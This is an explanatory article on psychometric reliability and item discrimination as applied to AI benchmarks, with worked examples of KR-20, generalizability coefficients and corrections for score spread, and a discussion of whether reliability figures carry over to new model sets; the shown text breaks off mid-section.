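# Whether the reliability of an AI benchmark carries over to other models, prompt formats and languages

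## What reliability and discrimination measure, and for whom

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers give to AI models to compare their scores. Psychometricians, who study the testing of people, have spent about a century working out how far to trust such scores, and AI researchers now use two of their statistics. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores, within a stated group of test-takers, that reflects real differences rather than measurement error. Discrimination is how sharply a single item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) described such methods as rarely applied to AI benchmarks, but several studies in 2026 have applied them.

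If a benchmark has a reliability of 0.95 across forty models, that figure is not enough by itself to conclude that the higher-scoring of two new models is better. Reliability is a ratio that depends on how widely the forty models' scores were spread as well as on how much error those scores contained. It also depends on the prompt format, the scorer and the language. To see what might carry over to the new pair, one has to consider the spread and the error separately.

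### True scores and error

Classical test theory, the oldest framework in the field, splits an observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

Traub and Rowley (1991), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Understanding Reliability*, define the true score as the average a test-taker would get over many hypothetical repetitions of the test. If a language model saw some of the answers during training, it will score too high every time, and the excess will be part of its true score, because only the scatter around the average counts as error. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, argues that nearly all current evaluations assume this model of test scores without stating it, since they report an average over questions and call it capability.

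Errors average out to zero whatever the true score, so they do not correlate with true scores, and the variances simply add:

σ²(X) = σ²(T) + σ²(E)

reliability = σ²(T) / σ²(X) = 1 − σ²(E) / σ²(X)

Traub and Rowley point out that an observed variance of 100 could be 90 parts true variance and 10 parts error variance, or 40 parts true and 60 parts error, and a single list of scores does not show which.

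The square root of the error variance is the standard error of measurement, which is in score points. Suppose the forty models' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, and so a variance of 225. With a reliability of 0.95, 5% of that variance, or 11.25, is error, which gives a standard error of about 3.4 points on each model's score. If the two new models score three points apart, the gap is smaller than the standard error on either score, despite the reliability of 0.95. This calculation also assumes that the new models' scores contain as much error as the old ones did. The reliability coefficient has no meaning for a single test-taker. Traub and Rowley treat it as a property of scores across a population, which is one side of a long dispute about whether a test can be called reliable at all.

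### Estimating reliability from one table of answers

Nobody can observe a true score, so psychometricians estimate reliability from repeated measurements. One way is to write two interchangeable forms of a test, give both to the same people and correlate the results. Traub and Rowley do this with 199 eighth-grade students and get correlations of 0.63 for a mathematics test and 0.86 for a vocabulary test. Few AI benchmarks come in two matched forms, but coefficient alpha needs only one because it treats the items as repeated measurements of the same thing.

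A textbook chapter, *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, derives it in a few steps. The variance of the total score equals the sum of the item variances plus the covariances between items. Assume that items covary only because they all reflect the true score. Then take the total variance, subtract the item variances, and divide by k(k − 1), the number of covariances among k items. This gives the average covariance, and multiplying it by k² gives the true variance of the whole test. Dividing by the observed variance yields

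α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσ²(item) / σ²(X))

An item scored as right or wrong has variance p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of test-takers who get it right. Alpha calculated with this formula is called KR-20, after the twentieth formula in a 1937 paper by Kuder and Richardson. The following invented example has six models and five items.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Score |
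|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | |
| p(1 − p) | 0.139 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.250 | 0.222 | |

The item variances sum to 1.056. The mean score is 3, the squared distances from it sum to 16, and dividing by six models gives a variance of 2.667. So

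KR-20 = 5/4 × (1 − 1.056 / 2.667) = 0.76

Leave out model F, change nothing else, and the same formula gives 0.29, because F supplied more than half of the squared spread.

Alpha equals a test's reliability only if every item reflects the true score equally strongly, and otherwise it tends to be too low. A high alpha also doesn't show that the items measure one thing. In an example from the same chapter, a twelve-item test made up of three clusters of items has an alpha of 0.84, although the factor common to all twelve accounts for only 54% of the variance in total scores.

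An analyst can also mistake what the coefficient measures. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) computed KR-20 on verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model judging written responses, and got 0.522. Reference verdicts with no scoring error gave 0.523, so the mediocre coefficient reflected the set of responses rather than the judge's errors.

### Discrimination as a correlation and as a slope

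In classical test theory, an item's discrimination is the correlation between the score on that item and the total score. Including the item in the total inflates the correlation somewhat, so many analysts use the score on the remaining items instead. In the table above, item 2 correlates 0.87 with the total and 0.76 with the rest, while item 5 correlates 0.65 with the total and 0.43 with the rest. Item 5 separates the models less cleanly because C solved it while B, which did better on the other four items, did not.

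Item 1 has a fairly high correlation with the rest of the test (0.72), but only because model F fails it. Models A to E all solve it, so it doesn't distinguish among those five.

This is why *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) defines discrimination "within a specified population". The study took reading-comprehension items with known discrimination among human students and recomputed the item-rest statistic from language models' answers. Within levels of language proficiency, the two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.231, so the items that separated strong students from weak ones only loosely matched those that separated strong models from weak ones. Replacing people with models is an extreme change of population. Replacing one set of models with another may affect discrimination less, but it can still have an effect. *Benchmark^2*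 (2026) computes a discriminability score for whole benchmarks, and for the small AIME 2024 mathematics set the 95% interval runs from 0.54 to 1.19, which the paper attributes to sensitivity to the particular models evaluated.

Item response theory arrives at discrimination by another route. It is a family of statistical models for the probability P that a test-taker of ability θ answers an item correctly. Analysts estimate the item's parameters from the answers of some set of AI models, the calibration models. The family has three common members:

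One-parameter: P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Two-parameter: P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Three-parameter: P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the item's position on the ability scale. Without guessing, a test-taker whose ability equals b has an even chance of answering correctly. The guessing rate c is the lowest probability of a correct answer, roughly 0.25 for a question with four options. The discrimination a determines how steeply the probability of a correct answer, P, rises with ability, θ. In the two-parameter model, P rises at a rate of a/4 per unit of ability where θ equals b. If a is 2, a model half a unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and a model half a unit below it 27%. If a is 0.5, the same two models succeed 56% and 44% of the time, so the item is of little use for distinguishing them.

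The one-parameter model gives every item the same slope, or discrimination, and a plain average over items implicitly assumes the same. Across seven benchmark suites, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that rankings by estimated ability and by average accuracy agreed less when the items' discriminations varied more.

Ability has no natural unit, so analysts usually set the calibration models' mean ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. A slope of 2 is therefore a slope per standard deviation of ability among those models.

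### Splitting the error into its sources

Classical test theory puts everything that is not true score into a single E. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in the 1960s, divides it by source. For a benchmark with models m, items i, prompt formats f and scorers s, the variance of a single score splits into

σ²(m) + σ²(i) + σ²(f) + σ²(s) + σ²(mi) + σ²(mf) + σ²(ms) + the remaining interactions and noise

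These parts are the variance components. σ²(m) is how much models differ after averaging over everything else, and σ²(i) is how much items differ in difficulty. σ²(mi) is the interaction between models and items, which is how much the gaps between models vary from item to item. This variation can change the models' order.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, split the variation in scores into components, using 350,000 judgments of 42 systems, each a model with a particular prompt configuration. On MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, two chatbot benchmarks on which a language model grades the answers, differences between systems made up only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variation. Among ten frontier models, the share was 1.9% to 4.2% on three of four item sets. These shares are for one judge's score on one answer. Averaging over many items shrinks some of the other components, so a benchmark with a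 small share can still be useful, but the share indicates how much averaging it needs.

The simplest design has every model answer every item once, in one format, with one scorer. Nobody can then separate the model-by-item interaction from leftover noise, so the two share one component, σ²(mi,e). Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, gives estimators based on the mean squares of an ordinary analysis of variance:

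σ²(m) = (MS(m) − MS(mi)) / number of items

σ²(i) = (MS(i) − MS(mi)) / number of models

σ²(mi,e) = MS(mi)

In the example table the mean squares are 0.640 for models, 0.217 for items and 0.157 for the residual. The components come to 0.097, 0.010 and 0.157. A model's reported score is an average over n items, and averaging divides the residual component by n, so the generalizability coefficient is

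Eρ² = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(mi,e)/n)

With n = 5, the coefficient is 0.097 / (0.097 + 0.031), or 0.76. It matches KR-20 because the two formulas are algebraically the same in this design. Unlike KR-20, the newer formula can also be used to project reliability for a different number of items. With n = 20, the projected value is 0.93 for a test of twenty such items. If the data also include different formats or scorers, their interactions with the models become separate terms in the denominator.

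An estimate of σ²(m) is limited by the number of models behind it and by how independent they are. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) ran five models on four benchmarks through four scaffolds (a scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions) and estimated a generalizability coefficient of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Even forty models may not be forty independent cases, because many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn that this dependence makes estimates look more precise than they are.

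### Ranking models, and reading one score alone

The generalizability coefficient leaves out the item component σ²(i) because, when all models answer the same items, a hard item lowers every score equally and does not change the gaps between models. Traub and Rowley give the example of a programming mistake that credits every applicant with ten extra correct answers. The mistake adds no measurement error in their sense, because it raises every true score by ten and does not change the order. Error that can affect comparisons is called relative error.

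Someone reading a single score is worse off. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that passes 60% on a test of dangerous knowledge. If the test's authors happened to pick easy items, the score is too high, and there is no second model whose equally inflated score would cancel the effect. Absolute error therefore includes item difficulty, and the matching coefficient, the index of dependability, is

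Φ = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + (σ²(i) + σ²(mi,e))/n)

In the example table, Φ is 0.74 against 0.76, a small drop because the five items differ little in difficulty. In Brennan's example of a writing test with three essay prompts and two raters, the drop is from 0.74 to 0.68.

The cancellation works only if the models face the same items under the same conditions. If one laboratory ran a random half of a benchmark and another ran the other half, any difference in difficulty between the halves would affect the comparison. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, make this point about leaderboards for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. They also estimated the reliability of the scores themselves and found it substantially lower than that of the rankings on every benchmark they checked.

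### Two things that "another population" can mean

Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, reserves "population" for the test takers and uses "universe" for the conditions of measurement. People who ask whether a benchmark's reliability holds "for another population" often confuse the two, but the evidence they need depends on which one they mean.

When a benchmark is run on a different set of models, the format, scorer and language stay the same but the model population changes. σ²(m) can then grow or shrink, as it did when model F was removed from the table, and the items may discriminate differently. For this reason, Hardy, Azam and colleagues advise re-estimating reliability whenever the set of models changes.

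The same models may also be tested under different conditions, such as a new prompt format or a translation. The concern is then an interaction such as σ²(mf), which arises when a format suits some models better than others. A study that used only one format cannot estimate this component separately. It becomes part of σ²(m), because an advantage that a model has only in that format can't be distinguished from ability. In Brennan's writing test, treating the three essay prompts as fixed, and so giving up any claim about other prompts, raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88 with the same data. A coefficient of 0.95 from one format, one scorer and one language is inflated in the same way.

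Using the same runs from nine agent benchmarks, Hardy, Azam and colleagues estimated reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the underlying models regardless of scaffold. Someone who tests two new models in a new prompt format changes both the population and the conditions, and needs evidence that the reliability carries over to each.

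### Validity, and consistency from run to run

A benchmark can be reliable without being valid. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes validity as a measure's success in capturing the construct it is meant to capture. A mathematics benchmark written in convoluted English might rank models very reliably by reading ability instead of mathematical ability. Adding similar items would raise the reliability coefficient without making the benchmark more valid.

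Engineers also use "reliability" for a single system's consistency over repeated runs, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) do in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. For one of their twelve metrics, they run each task several times, record the success rate p, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. An agent that succeeds on five of ten runs gets 0 for that task, one that succeeds on nine gets 0.64, and one that fails all ten gets 1, the maximum. This consistency has no fixed relation to the psychometric coefficient. If every agent on a leaderboard repeated itself exactly and all had the same score, each would be perfectly consistent, but there would be no true variance in their scores.

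*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) involves both senses and is about as close to the forty-model question as published work comes, although its instrument is a personality-style questionnaire, not a capability test. Its scales had alphas from 0.93 to 0.97 across 25 models, and scores from separate runs correlated at 0.965 or higher. The paper notes that the run-to-run figure applies to repeated samples from the same 25 models, and it treats generalization to a new sample of models as a separate claim with separate tests.

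## Why psychometricians say the scores are reliable, not the test

In a 1999 report with Leland Wilkinson as lead author, the American Psychological Association's task force on statistical inference reminded researchers that "a test is not reliable or unreliable". Reliability is a property of the scores that a particular population gets on the test, so researchers should calculate it for the data they are analyzing, even when their research is not about measurement. A year later Bruce Thompson and Tammi Vacha-Haase defended the same view in "Psychometrics is datametrics: The test is not reliable".

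Kline (2020), in *Psychometrics*, reports that Thompson and Vacha-Haase suspected people who think of reliability as an attribute of tests of treating it as a "black box". On this view, the test's developers establish its reliability once, and everyone else can expect the same precision from then on. Anyone who copies a reliability figure from the paper that introduced an AI benchmark into an evaluation of newer models is making the same assumption.

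The profession's main guidance, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, is more restrained. Three American organizations publish the *Standards* jointly, and one of them, the National Council on Measurement in Education, calls them the gold standard in their field on its page *Testing Standards*. According to the 2014 edition, the interpretation of a reliability analysis depends on the population tested. A coefficient from a nationally representative sample may differ significantly from one obtained in a more uniform group, such as a single community, so the *Standards* call for separate estimates for relevant subgroups where the samples are large enough.

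### Why the coefficient changes with the group

The true variance in a reliability coefficient is the spread of true scores in the group that takes the test, so reliability changes with the group even if the test and the error variance stay the same. In the earlier example, forty models had a reliability of 0.95 and an error variance of 11.25, which implies a true standard deviation of about 14.6 points. If ten closely matched models have a true standard deviation of only 4 points, the same error variance gives them a reliability of 0.59.

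The argument so far is arithmetic, which critics of the "scores, not tests" position don't dispute. Whether the error also changes with the group differs from test to test and has to be determined empirically. Kline's example is a reaction-time task in which people respond with video game controllers. It may give precise scores for teenagers and imprecise ones for elderly people who have never held a controller. A recalculation that allows only for the spread of true scores would miss this difference in precision.

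*No knowledge gap in human physiology after remote teaching* (2023) shows how much reliability coefficients can vary within one set of exam data. The full physiology exams, which second-year medical students took in person, had alphas between 0.83 and 0.88. The researchers then generated 10,000 synthetic exams from the data, each with 15 items and 30 students. These had a median alpha of only 0.58, and their alphas had a correlation of 0.93 with the standard deviation of the students' scores. The study attributed the low values mainly to low variation between the students drawn.

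That explanation is probably incomplete, because shortening a test also makes it less reliable. Removing three quarters of the items from an exam with a reliability of 0.85 should by itself lower the reliability to about 0.59. Test length doesn't affect the correlation of 0.93, since all the synthetic exams were equally long, but that correlation is partly built into the formula for alpha. Alpha compares the variance of the total score with the variances of the items, so it has to rise with the spread of total scores unless the item variances rise in proportion. The correlation therefore illustrates the arithmetic well but is weak evidence for anything else.

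### Collecting one test's coefficients across studies

If reliability depends on the group and the conditions, coefficients for the same test should differ between studies, and features of the studies should predict the differences. In 1998 Vacha-Haase proposed checking this with reliability generalization, a form of meta-analysis that examines reliability coefficients instead of the usual treatment effects. An analyst collects studies that used a test and records each coefficient along with features of the study, such as the number of items, the response format and the kind of people who took part. The analyst then works out the typical coefficient, how much the coefficients vary, and which features go with higher or lower values. Vacha-Haase tried the method on 87 coefficients from the two scales of the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a questionnaire on which people rate themselves on stereotypically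 masculine and feminine traits.

*Meta-analysis of coefficient alpha for scores on the Narcissistic Personality Inventory* (2018) is a much larger example, with about 496 coefficients for the overall scale. To test whether chance could account for the differences between them, the researchers calculated a statistic called Q. If every study were estimating the same underlying value, Q should be close to its degrees of freedom, which here were 494. It was 1,955,626, far more than chance alone could plausibly produce. But Q grows with sample size as well as with the differences between coefficients, so we can't tell from Q alone whether the differences were large enough to matter in practice.

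The number of items correlated 0.44 with reliability, which corresponds to about 19% of the variation in the coefficients. Versions with graded rating scales gave higher coefficients than the original version, in which people choose between two statements (the forced-choice format correlated −0.18 with reliability). Researchers had shortened or reformatted the inventory while keeping its name, so some of the variation in its reliability comes from differences between versions rather than between the people tested. Someone who thinks reliability is a property of the test could accept this and ask for a separate figure for each version.

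The influences on reliability were also hard to separate in the meta-analysis. No study reported every feature the researchers wanted to code, so a regression on all of them would have had no data. They had to correlate reliability with one feature at a time instead. If the shorter versions also tended to use a particular response format, these correlations can't show whether length or format affected reliability.

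Another weakness of the whole method is that it can include only coefficients that somebody calculated. Vacha-Haase and Thompson (2011), in *Score Reliability*, reviewed 47 reliability generalization studies, which together covered 12,994 research reports. Of these reports, 54.6% did not mention reliability at all, and another 15.7% only cited earlier values as if they applied to the new data. That leaves at most 29.7%, or roughly 3,900 reports, with a coefficient of their own. If researchers are more willing to publish a high coefficient than a low one, the averages in this literature are too high.

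### Borrowed coefficients

In 2000, Vacha-Haase, Lori Kogan and Thompson called the practice of citing an earlier value "reliability induction". The researcher takes a coefficient from one group and assumes that it holds for another. They compared the samples in published studies with those in test manuals in composition and variability. Composition matters because different kinds of people may make different errors or understand the items differently. Variability matters because reliability is the ratio of true-score variance to total score variance, which depends on how much the people in the sample differ.

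Kline's *Psychometrics Primer* says that borrowing a reliability estimate from another sample "requires explicit justification", but that researchers rarely compare the characteristics of their own sample with those of the sample they cite.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Reliability of Second Language Listening Tests (1991–2022)* describes researchers who used the published reliability of IELTS, an English exam with four sections, to support the listening section alone. A coefficient for all four sections together doesn't show how reliable the listening scores are. Even a published figure for the listening section might not have helped, because IELTS has many versions and the earlier study may have used a different one. The meta-analysis also found a statistically significant difference in reported reliability between studies that borrowed their coefficient from earlier work and studies that didn't.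 The equivalent mistake with an AI benchmark would be to cite the reliability of the total score in support of a ranking on one subject area.

### The case for a test's own reliability

In "Psychometrics versus datametrics" (2000), Shlomo Sawilowsky, a statistician at Wayne State University, commented on Vacha-Haase's reliability generalization method and on the editorial policies of *Educational and Psychological Measurement*, the journal that had published the method. Thompson and Vacha-Haase replied in the same volume with "Psychometrics is datametrics," and Sawilowsky then answered them.

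Smith (2011), in *Reliability generalization*, a doctoral dissertation that Sawilowsky supervised, develops the case against the method. One objection is that there are several kinds of reliability coefficient, and a meta-analysis that pools them averages quantities that are not interchangeable. Standard theory supports this. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, explain that the correlation between two forms of a test taken on the same day reflects error from the choice of items, while the correlation between two sittings of a single form reflects error from the occasion. A correlation between different forms taken on different days reflects both and will usually be lower. Three studies of one test could each report a different one of these coefficients and so disagree, even if neither the test nor the people had changed. The objection is weaker against a meta-analysis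 that uses only coefficient alpha, as the one on narcissism did.

Smith also objects that reliability coefficients can vary by chance. In computer simulations, Smith gave the same instrument to different samples and got different coefficients, which the dissertation attributes to sampling error. If that is right, the variation that impressed Vacha-Haase may reveal little about the test, just as polls of different samples can differ when public opinion has not changed.

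How large this effect is depends mostly on the number of test-takers. With n test-takers and k items, a common approximation gives the standard error of ln(1 − α) as

√(2k / ((k − 1)(n − 2)))

The 95% interval for alpha assumes that scores are roughly normal and that the items reflect the true score equally well. For a 20-item test with an alpha of 0.85, a sample of 30 people gives an interval from about 0.74 to 0.91, and a sample of 1,000 narrows it to between 0.84 and 0.86. For forty AI models, a long benchmark and an alpha of 0.95, the interval runs from about 0.92 to 0.97, but this generously assumes that the forty are independent draws from some population of models.

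This gives the critics a good argument for borrowing reliability estimates. Suppose a test's publisher has estimated reliability from 1,000 people, and a researcher then tests 30 people from the same population. The publisher's figure is a better estimate for that population than any the researcher can calculate from 30 people. A researcher who follows the advice to always use their own data discards the better estimate.

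Whether one accepts the argument depends on whose scores are meant, and the texts behind the "scores, not tests" position differ slightly on this. The task force wrote about a population of examinees, while Kline writes about the scores in a particular sample. If reliability is a property of a population, a coefficient calculated from a sample is only an estimate, and a larger study of the same population can provide a better one. On this reading, attributing reliability to scores is close to attributing it to tests, since "this test has a reliability of 0.85 for American eighth-graders" means much the same as the task force's wording. Lee and Harris quote Lee Cronbach's last paper, from 2004, on how little attention psychometricians had paid to the distinction between sample and population before 1951.

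Sampling error can't explain all of the variation, though. In Smith's simulations, the coefficient also changed with the composition of the sample and whether the selection was random. A sample of only strong students would have a different coefficient from the general population, even if it contained a million students. A publisher's figure based on the general population, however precise, would not be the reliability of the scores in a researcher's sample of strong students.

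### Whether the standard error carries over better

Another response is to use the standard error of measurement instead of a reliability coefficient. It leaves out the spread of true scores, the part of reliability that most obviously depends on the group. Lee and Harris describe the standard error as relatively insensitive to the characteristics of a particular group of test-takers, unlike reliability coefficients. A California state agency's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003) adds that the standard error is typically more relevant once an organization has adopted a test and has to interpret scores.

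Luck Lab's *Why experimentalists should ignore reliability and focus on precision* goes further. The lab, which studies people's brain activity and reaction times, objects that correlation-based measures such as alpha can change a lot depending on how similar the participants are. This can be badly misleading in an experiment. If a task slows almost everybody down by about 50 milliseconds, reliability will be low because people's true scores vary little, yet the slowing is easy to detect. An AI developer who wants to know whether a new model beats its predecessor is in a similar position, because the comparison depends on the size of the error rather than on how varied the other models on the leaderboard are.

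The standard error is still not a constant of the test. It is an average, as Lee and Harris's definition makes clear:

σ²(E) = the average, over the group, of each test-taker's own error variance

A test-taker's error variance depends on their true score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally difficult items, scored right or wrong, and the only error comes from which items its authors happened to choose. A model with a true score p, written as a proportion, has an error variance of p(1 − p)/100. The standard error is 5 percentage points for a model with a true score of 50%, 3 points at 90%, and 1.4 points at 98%. If the calibration models mostly scored around 50%, their standard error will be more than three times too large for new models that score around 98%. Psychometricians therefore estimate a conditional standard error for each part of the scale. Lee and Harris think the field has given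 these too little attention compared with reliability coefficients.

Selecting test-takers by their scores creates a different kind of problem. Classical test theory assumes that errors average out to zero in any subgroup, but Lee and Harris note an exception for subgroups selected on their observed scores. The ten highest entries on a leaderboard are such a subgroup. Some are there partly because their errors happened to be positive, and their scores would tend to drop on a fresh set of items. A standard error describes the scatter around a true score and does not correct for this.

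The standard error also depends on its units and on the sources of error in the original study. A standard error in percentage points cannot be compared with one on an ability scale, and one calculated from a single prompt format leaves out differences between formats, just as the coefficient does. Luck Lab's argument is a good reason to prefer the standard error to the coefficient, but researchers still have to check whether the new test-takers make errors of the same size.

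### What parameter invariance requires

Item response theory seems to improve on classical test theory by offering item statistics that are the same in every group. In classical test theory, an item's difficulty is the proportion of people who get it right, which falls if a weaker group takes the test. In item response theory, difficulty and discrimination define a curve that links ability to the chance of success. A weaker group has more members at the low end of the curve, but the curve itself doesn't change, so both parameters should be the same whoever takes the test. Psychometricians call this parameter invariance.

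The claim holds only if the curve fits the answers in both groups. If an item's true curve has a different shape from the one the analyst assumes, the best-fitting difficulty and slope will depend on which part of the curve the group's abilities cover. The items also have to measure the same ability in both groups. If a mathematics item requires knowing an obscure word that only one group knows, people with equal mathematical ability will have different chances of solving it, and no single curve can describe both groups.

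The two sets of estimates must also be on the same scale. Since analysts usually standardize ability within their own calibration group, two groups give two scales. Changing the scale from θ to θ* = Aθ + B leaves every probability in the two-parameter model as it was, provided that the difficulty b and the discrimination a change too:

b* = Ab + B

a* = a / A

Suppose an item has difficulty b = 1 and discrimination a = 2 when an analyst calibrates it on a broad set of models. A second analyst uses only strong models, whose mean is 1 and whose standard deviation is 0.5 on the first scale. Converting to the second scale means subtracting 1 and dividing by 0.5, so A = 2 and B = −2. The item now has b = 0 and a = 1, although every model has the same chance of solving it as before. Analysts undo the change of scale by finding the A and B that best line up the items common to both calibrations.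 Without that step, differences between published discriminations reflect the calibration groups as much as the items.

Xitao Fan tested the practical value of invariance in 1998 with data from a large statewide assessment in Texas. Fan drew random samples of students as well as samples that differed in sex or ability, estimated item statistics in each by both classical and item response methods, and checked how well the statistics agreed across samples. The item response statistics were about as stable as the classical ones, even though invariance was supposed to be the newer theory's main advantage.

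Fan's result is less damaging than it may look because the comparison rested on correlations, which show whether items keep their relative positions. In a weaker group, the proportion correct can fall on every item while the hardest items remain the hardest, and the correlation will stay high. The classical statistics could therefore look stable even though their values had changed. The result does show that fitting an item response model doesn't automatically make the statistics more stable.

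In a 2004 paper subtitled "When Pearson correlations are not enough", André Rupp and Bruno Zumbo described invariance as an ideal state that holds exactly only if the model fits perfectly in every population. In practice invariance can fail to different degrees, and a high correlation can hide some of these failures. For instance, suppose five items have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in one group and −2, −1, 0, 1 and 3 in another, on the same scale. The two lists correlate at 0.99. But if the last item has a discrimination of 1, a test-taker with an ability of 2 has a 50% chance of solving it in the first group and a 27% chance in the second. Checks of invariance should therefore include the individual items and the predicted probabilities.

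The reliability coefficient can differ between groups even if the items are perfectly invariant, meaning that their parameters are the same in every group. Suppose a set of items measures ability with an error variance of 0.1 throughout the relevant range. In a group with a true variance of 1, the reliability is 1/1.1, or 0.91. In a group with half the standard deviation, the true variance is 0.25 and the reliability is 0.25/0.35, or 0.71. An analyst can use the item parameters to predict the reliability for a new group without testing it, but only with an estimate of how ability is distributed in that group.

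### When borrowing is defensible

Both sides agree that a reliability coefficient doesn't apply to every group, and even the firmest opponents of borrowing one from another sample allow it under some conditions. Under the American Psychological Association's 2018 reporting standards, as the *Psychometrics Primer* summarizes them, authors should report reliability for their own scores "if possible" and describe the basic characteristics of any other sample whose coefficient they cite. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) say in *Rejoinder* that researchers need a new estimate when they use a test in a population other than the one it was developed for.

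Comparing the groups is worthwhile only if the version, length and part of the test are the same, which the IELTS researchers overlooked. The coefficient must also reflect the kinds of error that matter for the new use. Lee and Harris give the example of an investigator who wants to know whether applicants to a degree program would keep their rank order with different questions on a different day. Coefficient alpha from a single sitting ignores variation between days, so it probably overstates the reliability the investigator cares about. Similarly, coefficients from item response theory tend to be higher than classical ones because they usually assume that a repetition of the test would use items with identical parameters.

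The next two points are the ones Vacha-Haase, Kogan and Thompson compared: the composition of the sample and the spread of its scores. A difference in spread alone is easier to deal with. The NCME glossary has an entry for coefficients adjusted for differences in score variability, and the adjustment takes one line of algebra if the error variance is the same in both groups. No such formula exists for a difference in composition, which may have changed the error variance or the meaning of the items. Only answers from the new group can show whether it has.

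A company that has tested only two new AI models cannot estimate a useful reliability coefficient from their scores, so it has to use a figure from the original study. The standard error is a better choice than the reliability coefficient, particularly if the study reported it separately for different parts of the scale. The company would need to check that its models score in a range where the calibration models also scored, and that it ran the same items under the same conditions. It would also need some reason to think that the new models' errors are about as large as those of the calibration models. For example, it could run each new model on several random subsets of the items and compare the scatter in the scores with that of the calibration models.

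## Recalculating reliability when models are closer together or further apart

Suppose a benchmark had a reliability of 0.95 for its calibration models, whose scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, while the scores of a new group of models have a standard deviation of only 3 points. An analyst can correct the old figure without seeing the original answers, provided that the error variance is the same in both groups. In the old group it was

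σ²(E) = σ²(X, old) × (1 − old reliability)

Reliability in the new group is 1 minus this error variance divided by the new observed variance, so

new reliability = 1 − σ²(X, old) × (1 − old reliability) / σ²(X, new)

The old observed variance was 100 squared points, and 5% of it, or 5 squared points, was error. The new observed variance is 9, so reliability falls to 1 − 5/9, or 0.44. More than half of the variance in the new models' scores is error, although each score is as precise as before.

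*Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook on hiring tests, gives the rule, which relates the standard deviations and reliabilities of two groups, and notes that a wider range of ability raises reliability. If the new models had a standard deviation of 20 points, the same benchmark would have a reliability of 0.99. A benchmark's developers can therefore raise the reliability they publish by adding a few weak models to the calibration set.

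Only the ratio of the two standard deviations matters, so a short table covers many cases.

| Old reliability | New standard deviation is 3/4 of the old | 1/2 of the old | 3/10 of the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.60 | below 0 |

The last entry is negative, which a true reliability can't be, because error can't make up more than all of the variation. A negative result means either that the new models' scores contain less error than the old models' scores did or that the new standard deviation is too low by chance.

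When there are only a few models, the observed spread in their scores depends heavily on chance. If ten models have an observed standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 2.1 to 5.5, assuming roughly normal scores. With an error variance of 5, the corrected reliability could be anything from 0 to 0.83. Analysts can usually estimate the measurement error much more precisely than the spread. In Anand's data, the interval for the minimum detectable difference (the smallest gap between two systems that exceeds measurement error, here at 95% confidence) was about 7% either side of the estimate, while the interval for the variance between systems exceeded 100% of its estimate.

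The derivation also fails for models picked by their scores, such as the top ten on a leaderboard. Picking models by release date, or by their results on a different benchmark, avoids most of this problem.

Adding items could in principle restore the lost reliability. Lee and Harris give the standard formula for the reliability of a test that is u times as long:

reliability of the longer test = u × r / (1 + (u − 1) × r)

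With a reliability of 0.44, the benchmark would have to be five times as long to reach 0.80 and about 24 times as long to get back to 0.95. Adding items works only if the error comes from the choice of items. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, Hardy, Azam and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.148 for ranking the underlying models, and an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153, because most of the error came from the scaffolds.

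### Why the rule fails near the top of the scale

The assumption of constant error is weakest when the new models score much higher than the old ones, which is the usual situation with AI benchmarks. KR-21, the formula after KR-20 in Kuder and Richardson's paper, makes the problem easy to see because it needs only the number of items, the mean and the variance:

KR-21 = k/(k − 1) × (1 − M(1 − M) / (k × S²))

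Here k is the number of items, M is the mean score as a proportion, and S² is the variance of those proportions. The formula treats all items as equally difficult. If their difficulty varies, it gives a lower value than KR-20, so it serves as a lower bound.

For example, if the calibration models average 60% on a 1,000-item benchmark, with a standard deviation of 15 points, then M(1 − M) is 0.24 and k × S² is 22.5, so KR-21 is about 0.99. If a newer group averages 95%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, then M(1 − M) is 0.0475 and k × S² is 0.1, so KR-21 is about 0.53.

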